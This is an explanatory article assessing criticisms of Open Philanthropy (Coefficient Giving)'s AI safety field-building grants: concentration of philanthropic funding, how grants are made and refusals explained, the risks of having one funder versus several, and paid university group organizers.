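# Criticisms of Open Philanthropy's field-building grants and the concentration of funding

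## What does the program fund, and how much of the field depends on it?

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is an American organization that advises wealthy donors on where to give. It is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophe. It also funds global health, farm animal welfare, housing and several other causes. One of its AI teams, the Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building program, specializes in field-building, which means it pays for student groups, courses, fellowships, conferences and career advice that bring people into AI safety. Critics object that too many organizations depend on this one funder and that it says little about why it rejects projects. They also say that it spent too much on student groups, and that it recruits a narrow set of people and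 more of them than there are jobs. The strength of these criticisms depends partly on how large the program is and how much money is available elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Tuna says the couple chose not to hire their own foundation staff because they wanted research that other donors could use too (Stanford PACS, 2026). Other donors were slow to join, and the organization gave its wish to work with more of them as a key reason for renaming itself Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In 2025, other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed, or roughly a fifth (Coefficient Giving, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). Moskovitz and Tuna have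 supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away since it began (Smith, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, 2026).

### How a grant is made

The people who choose the grants are formally separate from the people whose money funds them. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual steps. A staff member, the investigator, talks to a possible grantee and writes a short case for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator spends one to three months looking into the proposal, which takes the applicant around 20 hours, and then writes a fuller case. Managers and senior leadership decide whether to give "conditional approval". Once they give it, the organization sends a formal recommendation to a body that holds money, such as Good Ventures or an outside charity that administers donors' accounts, and that body runs legal checks and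 pays the grant. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organization shortened the middle of this process for those two areas in 2026, and a typical grant there now needs active sign-off from one person besides the investigator.

The payer can formally refuse a grant, but over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone through, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. For an applicant, then, the staff's decision matters most. The donors can still influence what gets funded. The 99.5% covers only proposals that staff chose to put forward, so an area that a donor had ruled out in advance would not show up in it, and Good Ventures has withdrawn from some areas. Tuna and Moskovitz also hold two of the four seats on the board of the company that employs the investigators, according to Coefficient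 Giving's *Our Structure*.

Most teams at Coefficient Giving find their grantees themselves. The capacity-building program also keeps an open call. Rose and Bergal, in *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* (2024), invited applications from individuals and organizations on a rolling basis and expected to decide most of them within eight weeks. By March 2026, UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice to its faculty, listed a decision time of three months and an average grant of around $300,000. An open call produces refusals that teams doing their own searching mostly avoid, because people they never contact have no application to reject.

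### What the program buys

The program was formerly called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", which fairly describes its original focus. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Longtermism, a common view within EA, is that improving the far future is a moral priority. By May 2025 the program had made more than 1,270 grants worth over $440 million, an average of about $350,000 each, according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*.

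Rose and Bergal list training programs, events, groups, media, career advice, shared offices and online forums. They exclude general support for research, though they admit the boundary is fuzzy. Open Philanthropy funded students who run university groups through the University Organizer Fellowship, and had separate funding programs for people changing careers and for new courses.

Asya Bergal, who works on the team, named its biggest grantees in Bergal (2026), *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*:

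- MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with mentors
- the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA groups and conferences
- Constellation and LISA, shared workplaces for AI safety in Berkeley and London
- BlueDot Impact, which teaches online courses
- Tarbell, which trains journalists to cover AI
- 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity
- the events arm of the research organization FAR.AI

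The program also funds university groups. Open Philanthropy often highlights its grantee MATS, which received $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some students connected with Stanford. It began with a cohort of five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 fellows each.

According to Bergal, the program's 11 staff, who make up a third of the organization's AI grantmaking capacity, gave away over $150 million in 2025, or about $14 million each. A separate team gave $157 million to technical safety research that year, so the organization spent about as much on bringing people into the field as on the technical research that many of them hope to do. Coefficient Giving says its combined commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to pass $1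 billion in 2026.

### The multiplier argument

Bergal's case for spending so much on recruitment starts by comparing two ways to use a small amount of time. Someone can do direct work, or persuade an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of the friend's career. The second choice almost doubles the person's lifetime contribution.

Bergal puts this in words, but a little algebra makes it easier to see what the argument needs. Suppose a recruiter gives up *t* years of direct work. With probability *p* this causes another person to join the field, who stays for *Y* years and does work worth *r* times the recruiter's own. Recruiting is the better use of time if

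*p* × *r* × *Y* > *t*.

A student who spends one year running a university group might recruit someone equally able who stays in the field for thirty years. The year is worthwhile if the chance of causing that career is better than 1 in 30. If the recruit is half as able, the chance has to be better than 1 in 15, which still looks easy to achieve.

The argument depends on two premises. One is that the recruit is about as able as the recruiter, so that *r* is near 1. Bergal relies mostly on judgment for this, and says that there is no rigorous method behind the comparison with direct work. Bergal's bold judgment is that many of the people whom the larger safety organizations are now hiring at the margin could found or help lead a field-building organization, and would do more good there. When Bergal put this to Buck Shlegeris, the head of the research group Redwood Research, he replied that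 he did not know how many of them had the ability, but that those who did should strongly consider it.

The other premise is that deliberate effort can change careers at modest cost, so *p* is not tiny. Bergal supports this mainly with data from a 2023 survey of what had influenced people's careers, and also with a set of personal accounts that Bergal concedes are cherry-picked.

The accounts also show where the algebra can mislead. It should count only the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, guesses that the people around her at Oxford made her take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. That is a sixtieth of a thirty-year career, though it may understate the effect because the early start also led her to a summer fellowship. Her colleague Julian Hazell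 thinks he would probably have entered AI governance anyway, but later. If such cases are typical, the multiplier is real but considerably smaller than the simple version implies.

*Y* is also open to question. Coefficient Giving now plans for the possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, arrives within a few years. If only the next three years of work matter, the student organizer needs a 1 in 3 chance of causing a career, up from 1 in 30. A commenter on Bergal's essay replied that newcomers often do useful work within a year. That helps, but the other 27 years of the career still wouldn't count. Another commenter asked about the value of the work recruits give up, such as a decade spent feeding the homeless, which should be subtracted from *r*. Bergal also accepts that field-building can do harm by empowering the wrong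 people, and mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and EA donor whom a jury convicted of fraud. Bergal's best guess is that the good has clearly outweighed the harm.

### How concentrated is the money?

People quote several figures for the funder's share, which measure different things. The best known is from the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the EA movement, who put the funder's share of money for EA movement-building at around 70% in *Decision making and decentralisation in EA* (2023). He read this off a chart of known funding from 2012 to 2023, after subtracting money from the Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's collapsed foundation. The figure is historical and covers EA, which overlaps with AI safety field-building but is not the same thing.

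*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring needs, puts Open Philanthropy's share of all philanthropic funding for AI safety at "likely way over 50%", but gives no calculation. Readers can calculate a share from the figures in *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), which lists eleven funders, though many of its entries are best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) |
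|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Six smaller funders | 29 | 50 |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 56% |

The 2025 figure seems fairly robust. Using Coefficient Giving's own total of $351 million instead of the bulletin's $400 million lowers the share only to 70%. Other errors would make the share too low. The bulletin leaves out grants that Coefficient Giving did not publish, and it may inflate the total by counting some money twice when one funder gives through another.

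The fall to 56% is much less certain, because nearly all of it depends on two forecasts. The figure for Longview, which advises other donors, comes from doubling its growth over the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is an estimate based on $130 million of announced grants. If Longview only repeated its 2025 giving and the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing, Coefficient Giving's share would be about 80%. Neither is likely, but the claim that the field is diversifying depends heavily on money that its new funders have only begun to pay out.

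Critics of this funding have reached similar figures. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, maps the funding of groups that warn about AI, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her work to argue that public distrust of AI is manufactured. Fortune (2025) reported that in late 2025 she put the total from a handful of EA-linked donors at more than $1 billion, with Moskovitz's organization by far the largest donor. Her October 2026 map totals $2.88 billion, of which about $2.03 billion, or a little over 70%, comes from Coefficient Giving. She left a further $868 million out of that total. Including it would put Coefficient Giving's share between about 54%, if none of the extra money is Coefficient Giving's, and 77%, if all of it is. Her total also combines past and projected grants, so it doesn't represent funding in any single year.

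Open Philanthropy therefore seems to provide roughly 55% to 75% of philanthropic funding for AI safety. This range excludes what AI companies and governments spend on safety themselves. None of these estimates covers AI safety field-building separately, and Open Philanthropy's share of that funding could well be different.

For an individual project, Open Philanthropy's overall share of funding matters less than whether the project can find money elsewhere after a refusal, which depends heavily on its size. MacAskill judged in 2023 that an EA movement-building project with a budget of $1 million a year or more probably needed Open Philanthropy's funding. Judging by the bulletin, the same was broadly true of AI safety in 2025. Manifund, an open funding platform, made 234 grants that year from about $6 million, or about $26,000 each, and the Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000.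 Someone who wanted to run a reading group or a weekend workshop could apply to several funders, but a fellowship with a permanent staff had perhaps three options besides Open Philanthropy. The most open of these, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, averaged under $400,000 a grant.

New donors may not change this as much as the totals suggest. Investors expect Anthropic and OpenAI to go public, which would make many of their staff rich, and Smith reports that Coefficient Giving is likely to be one of the two main channels for the donations that follow. The same investigators would still choose the grantees for donations that go through it.

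## How does a dominant funder shape the field, and does it explain its refusals?

Coefficient Giving, already the largest funder, will get larger if new AI fortunes flow through it. Jack Lewars, who runs a firm that advises major donors, argued in 2026 that the money would do more good if it created a second organization of the same size. He compares the current situation to a monopsony, a market with many sellers and one buyer. He thinks many of Coefficient Giving's grantees have no one who could replace it as their main supporter if it withdrew.

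### The case for several large funders

The concentration of funding harms grantees most directly, because one program officer, deciding under uncertainty, can determine whether an organization survives. Lewars says he has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea, so the funder influences choices that it never reviews. Its mistakes also matter more than they would in a field with more funders, because a good project that one investigator misjudges may find no other funding. Lewars doubts that colleagues in one office catch each other's errors as well as people in separate organizations do. A scandal or a fall in the main donor's wealth would also affect the whole field at once. This happened on a smaller scale in 2022, when the collapse of Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX brought an end to the Future Fund.

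Lewars also doubts that one organization can make grants of every size well. A $100,000 grant to start something needs a quick decision and some tolerance for failure, while a $100 million grant needs a long investigation. Founders also tend to design projects they expect the funder to like, so its priorities affect which proposals anyone writes. This effect is the hardest to observe because there is no record of projects that nobody proposed.

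Lewars discloses that he sells advice to donors and manages a small fund that could gain if they spread their money more widely. He doesn't want Coefficient Giving to shrink. His claim that it gives at least ten times as much as almost any other AI safety funder was roughly right for 2025, but if the forecasts for 2026 are correct, Longview alone will give about a third as much as Coefficient Giving.

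An earlier, more radical proposal came in January 2023, when about ten anonymous members of the EA movement published "Doing EA Better", an essay of more than 20,000 words. They wanted the big funding bodies to split into smaller independent ones within three years, and the movement to make funding decisions collectively within five. They suggested starting with small amounts of money, and having random samples of members review an existing committee's choices. They said they hid their names because they could lose future grants for making fundamental criticisms. Such fear is a drawback of depending on a funder even if it is mistaken, and it may have been. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, later said that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental premises.

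The main reply was that a community does not own its donors' money, that Open Philanthropy's interest in members' advice gave them no right to control its spending, and that a boycott would put their own jobs at risk and scare off new donors. Moskovitz said he had seriously considered sharing control, but could not see how to choose voters without inviting a takeover by people who wanted the money. Alexander Berger, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, added that arguments from democratic principle would favor giving a say to a much wider public than EA. He was more persuaded by the argument that more decision-makers might judge better.

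The reply that funders own their money rebuts the claim that others should control it, but doesn't address the harms of concentrated funding. Lewars's version of the criticism avoids the ownership objection because he addresses people who have not yet given their money away and can give it wherever they like.

### What happened when the main donor withdrew

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and to stop expanding into new ones by default. Berger announced the change, apologized to the grantees for the surprise, and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. He named only one affected area, research on whether digital minds could have moral status. Readers inferred others, including work on wild animals and on farmed shrimp. The 5% figure is a poor guide to the effect on these areas, because a cut that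 is small for the donor can remove most of a neglected field's income.

Moskovitz said money was not his main constraint. Each funding area also used up energy, attention and political influence, and he felt responsible for what his money paid for. He had once suggested endowing an independent body to make the more unusual grants, but colleagues persuaded him that critics would blame him anyway. In San Francisco, he said, people held him responsible for a controversial district attorney because a group that received a 2019 grant for unrelated work later supported the attorney.

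Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the online forum LessWrong, thought reputation mattered more than Moskovitz admitted. He said Open Philanthropy now avoided anyone who might say something strange or embarrassing, and that a group could lose support for good work because it was associated with unwelcome ideas. He had a stake in the dispute, since Lightcone could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money, and he called parts of his account speculative. Moskovitz replied that "reputation" was too narrow a word for his concerns.

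Habryka and Moskovitz agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggested. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy declined to fund his work on two platforms for other donors and discouraged him from pursuing it. Moskovitz said that he too wanted more funders, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. If Habryka's account is right, Open Philanthropy helped keep itself the dominant funder, whether or not anyone intended that.

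The sharpest disagreement was about politics. Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of center, because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party. He said AI policy groups would then avoid working with Republicans for fear of losing their income. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not want to fund some kinds of right-of-center advocacy, but said the limits were much narrower than Habryka supposed. He said that many existing grantees worked with Republicans, and that his team sent conservative proposals to other donors, who had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions. But good proposals were scarce, he said, and his team had found only a few after years of searching.

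Habryka did not believe this. He thought the team didn't know most of the people who could do such work, partly because of its own earlier choices. Both men could be right about what they saw. If conservatives expect the largest funder to turn them down, few will spend months preparing a proposal, and the funder will then truthfully report that few good ones exist. The exchange doesn't show how much of the shortage arose this way. In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to consider funding work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-center AI policy, case by case. A marked rise in good conservative proposals since then would suggest that the old limits had been holding them back.

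The episode supports Lewars's claims that grantees depend on the funder and that the funder has the power to shape proposals. It is weaker evidence that a grantee cannot survive losing the funder's support. Muehlhauser said his colleagues had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors in the previous year, some of it to organizations that Good Ventures had stopped funding. But he said those donors decline most of the proposals his colleagues recommend, so a grantee could not count on replacing the lost money.

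### The risk of having more funders

Lewars takes seriously a drawback of adding funders, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether a project happens. A project that four funders consider dangerous will still go ahead if a fifth likes it.

If each funder has a 10% chance of wrongly backing a particular harmful project, and five funders decide independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Having more funders also makes good projects more likely to be funded. If each funder wrongly refuses a good project half the time, the chance that all five refuse it is only 0.5⁵, or 3%.

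Whether having more funders is better depends on how much damage the harmful projects do. Going from one funder to five adds 31 percentage points to the chance of funding a harmful project and takes 47 points off the chance of missing a good one. If there are ten good proposals for every harmful one, the extra funders do more good than harm unless a harmful project does at least fifteen times as much damage as a good one does good. A clumsy political campaign that turned one party against AI safety might do that much damage, but it is hard to imagine a student course doing so.

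Lewars replies that funders who compare notes can avoid much of the curse. One simple version of this is a rule that nobody funds a project unless at least one other funder would also back it:

| | Harmful project gets funded | Good project gets refused |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 10% | 50% |
| Five funders, any one can act | 41% | 3% |
| Five funders, two must agree | 8% | 19% |

On these numbers, five funders who follow the rule do better than a single funder on both counts. They would have to follow it even when one of them felt sure the others were wrong.

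These calculations all assume that the funders judge independently, which they probably don't. If the five share a single judgment half the time and judge independently the other half, and any one of them can act, they fund the harmful project about a quarter of the time and miss the good one about as often. More correlation makes the curse milder, but it also removes much of the reason for having five funders. Lewars concedes that new foundations might hire from the same pool of like-minded people. That pool is small. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide.

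### What applicants learn from a refusal

In June 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, tried to find out who these grantmakers were. Open Philanthropy and several other funders had turned his group down, and it had run out of money. His complaint concerns grants for AI governance, which Open Philanthropy handled separately from field-building.

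Green-Lowe went through the online profiles of staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Among those working on AI safety, he found nobody who had made grants outside the EA world, though a few had worked at ordinary charities, including one who had spent a decade in a senior fundraising job. He thinks this lack of outside grantmaking experience helps explain why none of the five used written scoring criteria for most AI governance applications. In an earlier job, he had refereed applications for homelessness funding in about 30 American counties, where judges awarded points from a published list, so applicants could roughly predict their scores. For example, a housing program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised.

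The census shows where the staff came from, but not whether they chose badly. The complaint about Open Philanthropy's explanations has better support. In its refusal, Open Philanthropy praised the center's policy ideas, doubted its political skill and said that its counterfactual effect fell short of an especially high bar for lobbying groups. This was a real explanation, much more than the form letter Green-Lowe received from the Long-Term Future Fund, but he could not tell how far short the center had fallen or what would have been enough. He could connect the refusal email to only three of the six considerations that Open Philanthropy had published for such grants.

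One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that applicants would game published targets, for instance by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. He answered that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and could override the total score if it explained why. Green-Lowe himself raises a bigger difficulty, which is that nobody can observe whether a policy paper made an AI catastrophe less likely in the way that a county can count apartments. Scoring would make a funder more consistent and show applicants what it values, but not whether it values the right things. It might suit field-building better than the governance grants he had in mind, because a funder can at least count how many of a fellowship's graduates find work in the field.

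Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy published a detailed account of most of its grants. On the page that explained the exceptions, it said that clear writing takes scarce staff time and that some information is sensitive, for example because a grantee objects to its publication. It gave these reasons for grants it had made. Staff time is an even stronger reason not to explain refusals, since there are more of them, but sensitivity is a weaker one, because a private note to the applicant need not embarrass anyone.

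Muehlhauser said that his organization declines the vast majority of the opportunities it comes across, often because another funder would suit them better or because the team has other priorities that quarter. He also said that most of the guesses he had heard about particular refusals were wrong. This is a good reason to distrust rumors, but also to explain more refusals. If applicants usually guess wrong, some will fix things that were never the problem, or abandon projects that another funder would have liked. Moskovitz, however, said he would choose to be "less legible" about specific decisions because every detail gave critics something more to attack.

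An AI governance grantmaker quoted anonymously in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, who had started in the profession young, defended hiring junior staff with little experience. The grantmaker said that senior people in AI safety are scarce and often do more good where they are. Experienced outsiders don't always work out, the grantmaker added, while a young person who shares the funder's aims can learn the job. The grantmaker also thought that years of advocacy teach people less than one might expect, because advocates rarely find out which of their efforts worked. The first two points are reasonable, but the third weakens the defense. Grantmakers get even less feedback than advocates, so it is unclear how a junior hire would learn to choose grants well.

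Open Philanthropy has itself shown that a funder can explain refusals without writing to everyone at length. In 2025 another of its teams invited proposals from groups that raise money for highly cost-effective charities. It received 40 applications and funded 11, for a total of about $1.6 million. *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Giving RFP* (Basnak, 2025) lists the most common reasons promising applications fell short. Some groups raised money for charities that the team considered less effective. Others wanted to run expensive experiments, while the team preferred cheap ones, such as a $20,000 trial in Turkey. Still others expected to raise only about $1.50 to $2.50 per dollar spent and would need three years or more to show whether they could do better.

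These reasons took up only three paragraphs, and future applicants can use them. The method would need changes for the capacity-building program, which takes applications all year and cannot measure its results in dollars raised. One applicant to AI safety funders has suggested a version that might fit, in which staff would record the main reasons for each decision and publish the totals from time to time. Applicants would not learn why a particular project was rejected, but they could see whether most refusals came from doubts about the plan, the people or the price.

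### What the Anthropic listing could change

Better explanations would help applicants find other funders, of which there may soon be more. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the company raised a record $81.3 billion, and another $26 billion in a private sale. That money belongs to the company, but its founders and staff now own shares with a market price, which matters more for charities.

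Two pledges linked to Anthropic are each worth more than ten times what Coefficient Giving has given away in its whole history. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that the company was worth $1.5 trillion at its debut. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, reported that the company had also pledged at least 5% of its shares to a public-benefit fund. At the debut valuation, that would be about $75 billion.

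Little of this will reach AI safety groups soon. Pollard notes that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and that nobody knows which causes they will choose. Global health and animal charities are hoping for the money too. Lewars doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving each year without trouble. If he is right, donations to the existing organizations could go unspent for years, which strengthens the case for building new ones.

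The co-founders could create several funders large enough to pass Lewars's test, but these funders would all depend on Anthropic's shares. They would lose money together if the shares fell, and all might hesitate to support a group that wanted to restrict the company, so five such funders might be little better than one for a critic of Anthropic.

Coefficient Giving has a similar problem, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. If he still owns the shares, he gains when the company does well. If he has given them to a charity, he no longer gains personally, but the charity's budget still rises and falls with the share price. Either way, the field's largest donor has had a financial interest in a company that many of its grantees study, advise or criticize.

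There is little evidence so far that this has changed which grants get made. In late 2024 Muehlhauser called the leading AI companies' safety precautions inadequate and said grantees criticized the companies too rarely. Around the same time, even Habryka thought criticizing Anthropic was only slightly risky for a grantee. But both men wrote before the listing, when far less money depended on the company's reputation. An organization that wants to criticize Anthropic freely would be safer with at least one large supporter who owns no Anthropic shares.

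## Was the spending on university groups excessive, and did it work?

In late 2021 and early 2022, Open Philanthropy thought the field had more money than it could easily spend, and it looked for ways to give money away faster. One way was to fund university groups, which are student clubs about EA or AI safety that run reading groups, dinners and weekend retreats.

### Paying students to run clubs

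In August 2022 Bergal and Claire Zabel, who led the capacity-building program at the time, introduced the University Group Organizer Fellowship, which replaced a similar scheme at CEA. The fellowship paid people for time spent running a group and covered the group's expenses. Open Philanthropy later quoted a typical rate of $21–27 an hour for American undergraduates, and $2,000 to $40,000 a year for expenses such as food, rooms and retreats. Most recipients worked 15 hours a week or less. An undergraduate working 15 hours a week over a 30-week academic year would have received about $9,500 to $12,000.

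Student clubs in most other fields rely on volunteers. One commenter on later changes to the scheme guessed that an ordinary committee member works two to five hours a week for a club and usually shares the work with others.

The fellowship was a small part of the program's budget. Between 2022 and April 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.9 million for its organizers at more than 100 universities and cities, a little over 1% of what the program had given away by May 2025. If the fellowship was excessive, that is more likely because of how the money affected the groups than because of the amount.

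Zabel wanted to make organizing a career that talented people would choose, and had heard of promising people who lost interest when the pay was low. Bergal and Zabel defended higher pay with the example of raising an organizer's rate from $20 to $35 an hour. Zabel was fairly confident that the raise would be worth the money if it increased the chance of a very strong group, rather than a middling one, by 5 percentage points. For someone working 450 hours a year, the raise costs $6,750, so each additional strong group costs $6,750 ÷ 0.05, or $135,000 a year. If a strong group produces five more promising members a year than a middling one, each additional member costs $27,000. That could be a bargain, but the 5 points were a guess, and Zabel called the higher pay an experiment worth trying for a few years.

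Bergal's advice to applicants suggests that some of the money made little difference. Bergal said that anyone who organized for more than five hours a semester should strongly consider applying, even if they would have done the same work for nothing. Bergal argued that pay improves the quality of people's work and shows other students that the work is valued. Those benefits may be real, but they are much smaller than the benefit of a group that would not otherwise exist.

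### The complaint about free spending

Four months before that announcement, George Rosenfeld wrote in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (2022) that most of EA groups' generous spending was probably worthwhile. But he now answered objections to the spending more often than objections to EA's ideas, and some came from committed members. EA had taught these members that about $5,000 can save a life, and at that rate the money for one organizer's yearly stipend could save two lives.

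Rosenfeld also worried about the judgment of the people who stayed. He imagined a new student who reads a free book about EA, learns that starting a longtermist group brings pay, conference flights and free retreats, and so has little reason to look hard for flaws in longtermism. He had met several organizers who were not convinced by longtermism but pursued the funding anyway, and had heard people discuss, perhaps jokingly, pretending to believe in EA for a free trip. Grantees might also find it harder to publish criticism. He argued that as funding shaped more people's views, the movement would depend more on the judgment of a few grantmakers.

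Several readers replied that thrift puts people off too. One had doubted EA's seriousness because it hesitated to pay for things that seemed clearly worth the cost. Another said that job candidates sometimes asked why salaries were so high, but more often asked why they were not higher. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thought that frugality had once been a hard-to-fake sign of altruism but had also kept out people with dependents or little money.

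All of this evidence is anecdotal, and the two sides may have met different people. A job candidate with a competing offer from a technology company will probably judge high pay differently from a first-year student who has come to hear about charity, and the student's reaction matters more for university groups.

Bergal and Zabel accepted that the results of organizing are hard to measure, and that higher pay could attract people who did not share the program's goals. They relied on careful selection to keep such people out. By then the program had offered money to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly. Its published list of essential qualities for an organizer did not include caring about the group's aims until a commenter pointed this out and Bergal added it.

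The best-known target of the wider complaint was Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA, bought it in April 2022 for workshops and conferences. According to Good Ventures, two grants for buying, renovating and running it came to £17.3 million, or about $23.2 million. That is roughly four times what the organizer fellowship paid out in its first two years. The program argued that the charity could resell the house, so the real cost would probably be in the low millions of dollars. It also said that renting a venue near a center of EA activity often cost $30,000 to $100,000 an event.

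The resale went badly. Max Daniel, who led Open Philanthropy's later evaluation of the project, recommended ending the Abbey's funding and putting the house up for sale. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) gives the price as £5.95 million. Effective Ventures (2025) blamed market conditions for country estates and said it preferred not to speculate on a recovery. The grants exceeded the sale price by about £11.4 million, or $15 million, though part of that money paid for running the venue. The program reasonably counted the resale value, but its estimate of the final cost was several times too low. Berger later said he had been wrong not to object to the grant.

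### The changes of December 2024

By late 2024 the program had moved toward Rosenfeld's view, and Open Philanthropy had hired him. Eli Rose, who works on the program, announced new rules for applications after 2024 in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose, 2024). Rose corrected the post in January 2025 to say that graduate students running groups outside EA could still receive stipends.

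| | EA groups | AI safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| Food, rooms, retreats | Passed to CEA | Kept |
| Undergraduate stipends | Ended | Ended |
| Graduate stipends | Ended | Kept |
| Full-time organizers who are not students | Passed to CEA | Kept |

Rose said that EA groups went to CEA because small grants to students take a lot of attention and CEA already gave organizers mentoring and retreats. Rose also said that Good Ventures wanted to concentrate on fewer things, although it was not leaving the area, and that the program still thought highly of student groups.

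Ending undergraduate stipends was a harder decision. In the program's surveys of organizers it had funded, stipends on average increased their motivation, their hours and how effective they felt. Rose called the effect substantive but not enormous. But organizers also said that other students often viewed the payments mildly or moderately negatively, or that they were reluctant to mention being paid. Rose thought that students who already had to explain unusual ideas should not have to defend their pay as well, and linked to Rosenfeld's post.

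In 2022 Bergal and Zabel said they would rather explain an unconventional choice than avoid a good one for fear of disapproval. The program later learned that some of the disapproval came from the students it hoped to recruit, which is a better reason to change course than bad publicity. It did not report the result of Zabel's experiment, and Rose gave no figure for how many more strong groups the stipends had produced.

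In the comments, Habryka argued that trying to look frugal can cost more than it saves. If stipends were a cost-effective way to do good, ending them meant spending more elsewhere to achieve the same result. He also thought organizers would find the decision harder to explain, since a club that teaches students to judge spending by its results would have to admit that its funder had dropped a useful payment because people found it odd. He said people respect consistent principles, so the decision would damage EA's reputation in the long run.

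Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, called this circular. If stipends drive away recruits, a funder that counts that harm is still judging by cost-effectiveness. A third commenter pointed out that paid organizers can do more than volunteers without being worth the extra money. These replies answer the charge of inconsistency, but not Habryka's prediction about reputation, which nobody has tested. The published evidence describes a moderate benefit and a mild or moderate harm but quantifies neither, so an outsider can't say which was larger. Volunteers run most student clubs, so it was reasonable to stop paying every organizer by default.

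Leaving nothing for undergraduates who needed the money was less reasonable. A commenter called Jason pointed out that running a group helps people get jobs in the field, so unpaid organizing favors students whose families can support them. He suggested stipends for those in financial need, capped at normal student wages. When the Centre for Effective Altruism explained its side of the changes, an organizer whom Open Philanthropy had paid replied that the grant was the most important thing that let her start her group. Without it she would probably have needed a job, which she could not have combined with her studies and the group.

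Another reader guessed that few organizers were in this position, but a commenter cited surveys in which 56% of full-time British undergraduates and 43% of full-time American students had jobs. The British students worked an average of 14.5 hours a week, close to what a typical fellow spent on organizing, so few students could do both. Rose also acknowledged that some organizers could not have done the work without the stipend. Need-based stipends would have kept this benefit and been easier to defend to a skeptical student.

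The Centre for Effective Altruism said it would consider paying part-time organizers. When it reopened its grants after a two-month pause, its *Group Support Grants are back* (2025) described them as covering basic group expenses. Open Philanthropy stopped running the rest of its own scheme in July 2025, and Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding* now directs AI safety groups to Kairos, which mentors them. According to Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, groups would get about as much as before. Those without a legal entity would receive expense money on a card with a spending limit instead of in an organizer's bank account, which removes some of the temptation Rosenfeld described.

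### What the surveys can show

The main evidence that university groups work comes from two Open Philanthropy surveys of people who were working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so. In the 2023 survey, 329 people listed the four most important influences on their careers, without a list to choose from. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal reports that 60% named at least one organization or program that the team was funding. University groups were the most common answer, named by 82 people (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and EA conferences (12%).

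These are large shares for things a funder can pay for. But the funder ran the survey, which may have reminded people of its grantees, and it found some respondents through field-building organizations. Bergal discloses both problems and says the team tries to correct for them. The answers also mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. Only six people named MATS, now one of the program's largest grantees, so the survey is a poor guide to what influences people today.

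The fellowship began in mid-2022, so most of the groups that respondents remembered had influenced them before it could have paid their organizers. The earlier survey, from 2020, mainly covers influences from 2015 to 2018. Both surveys are therefore better evidence that student groups can change careers than that paying the organizers helped.

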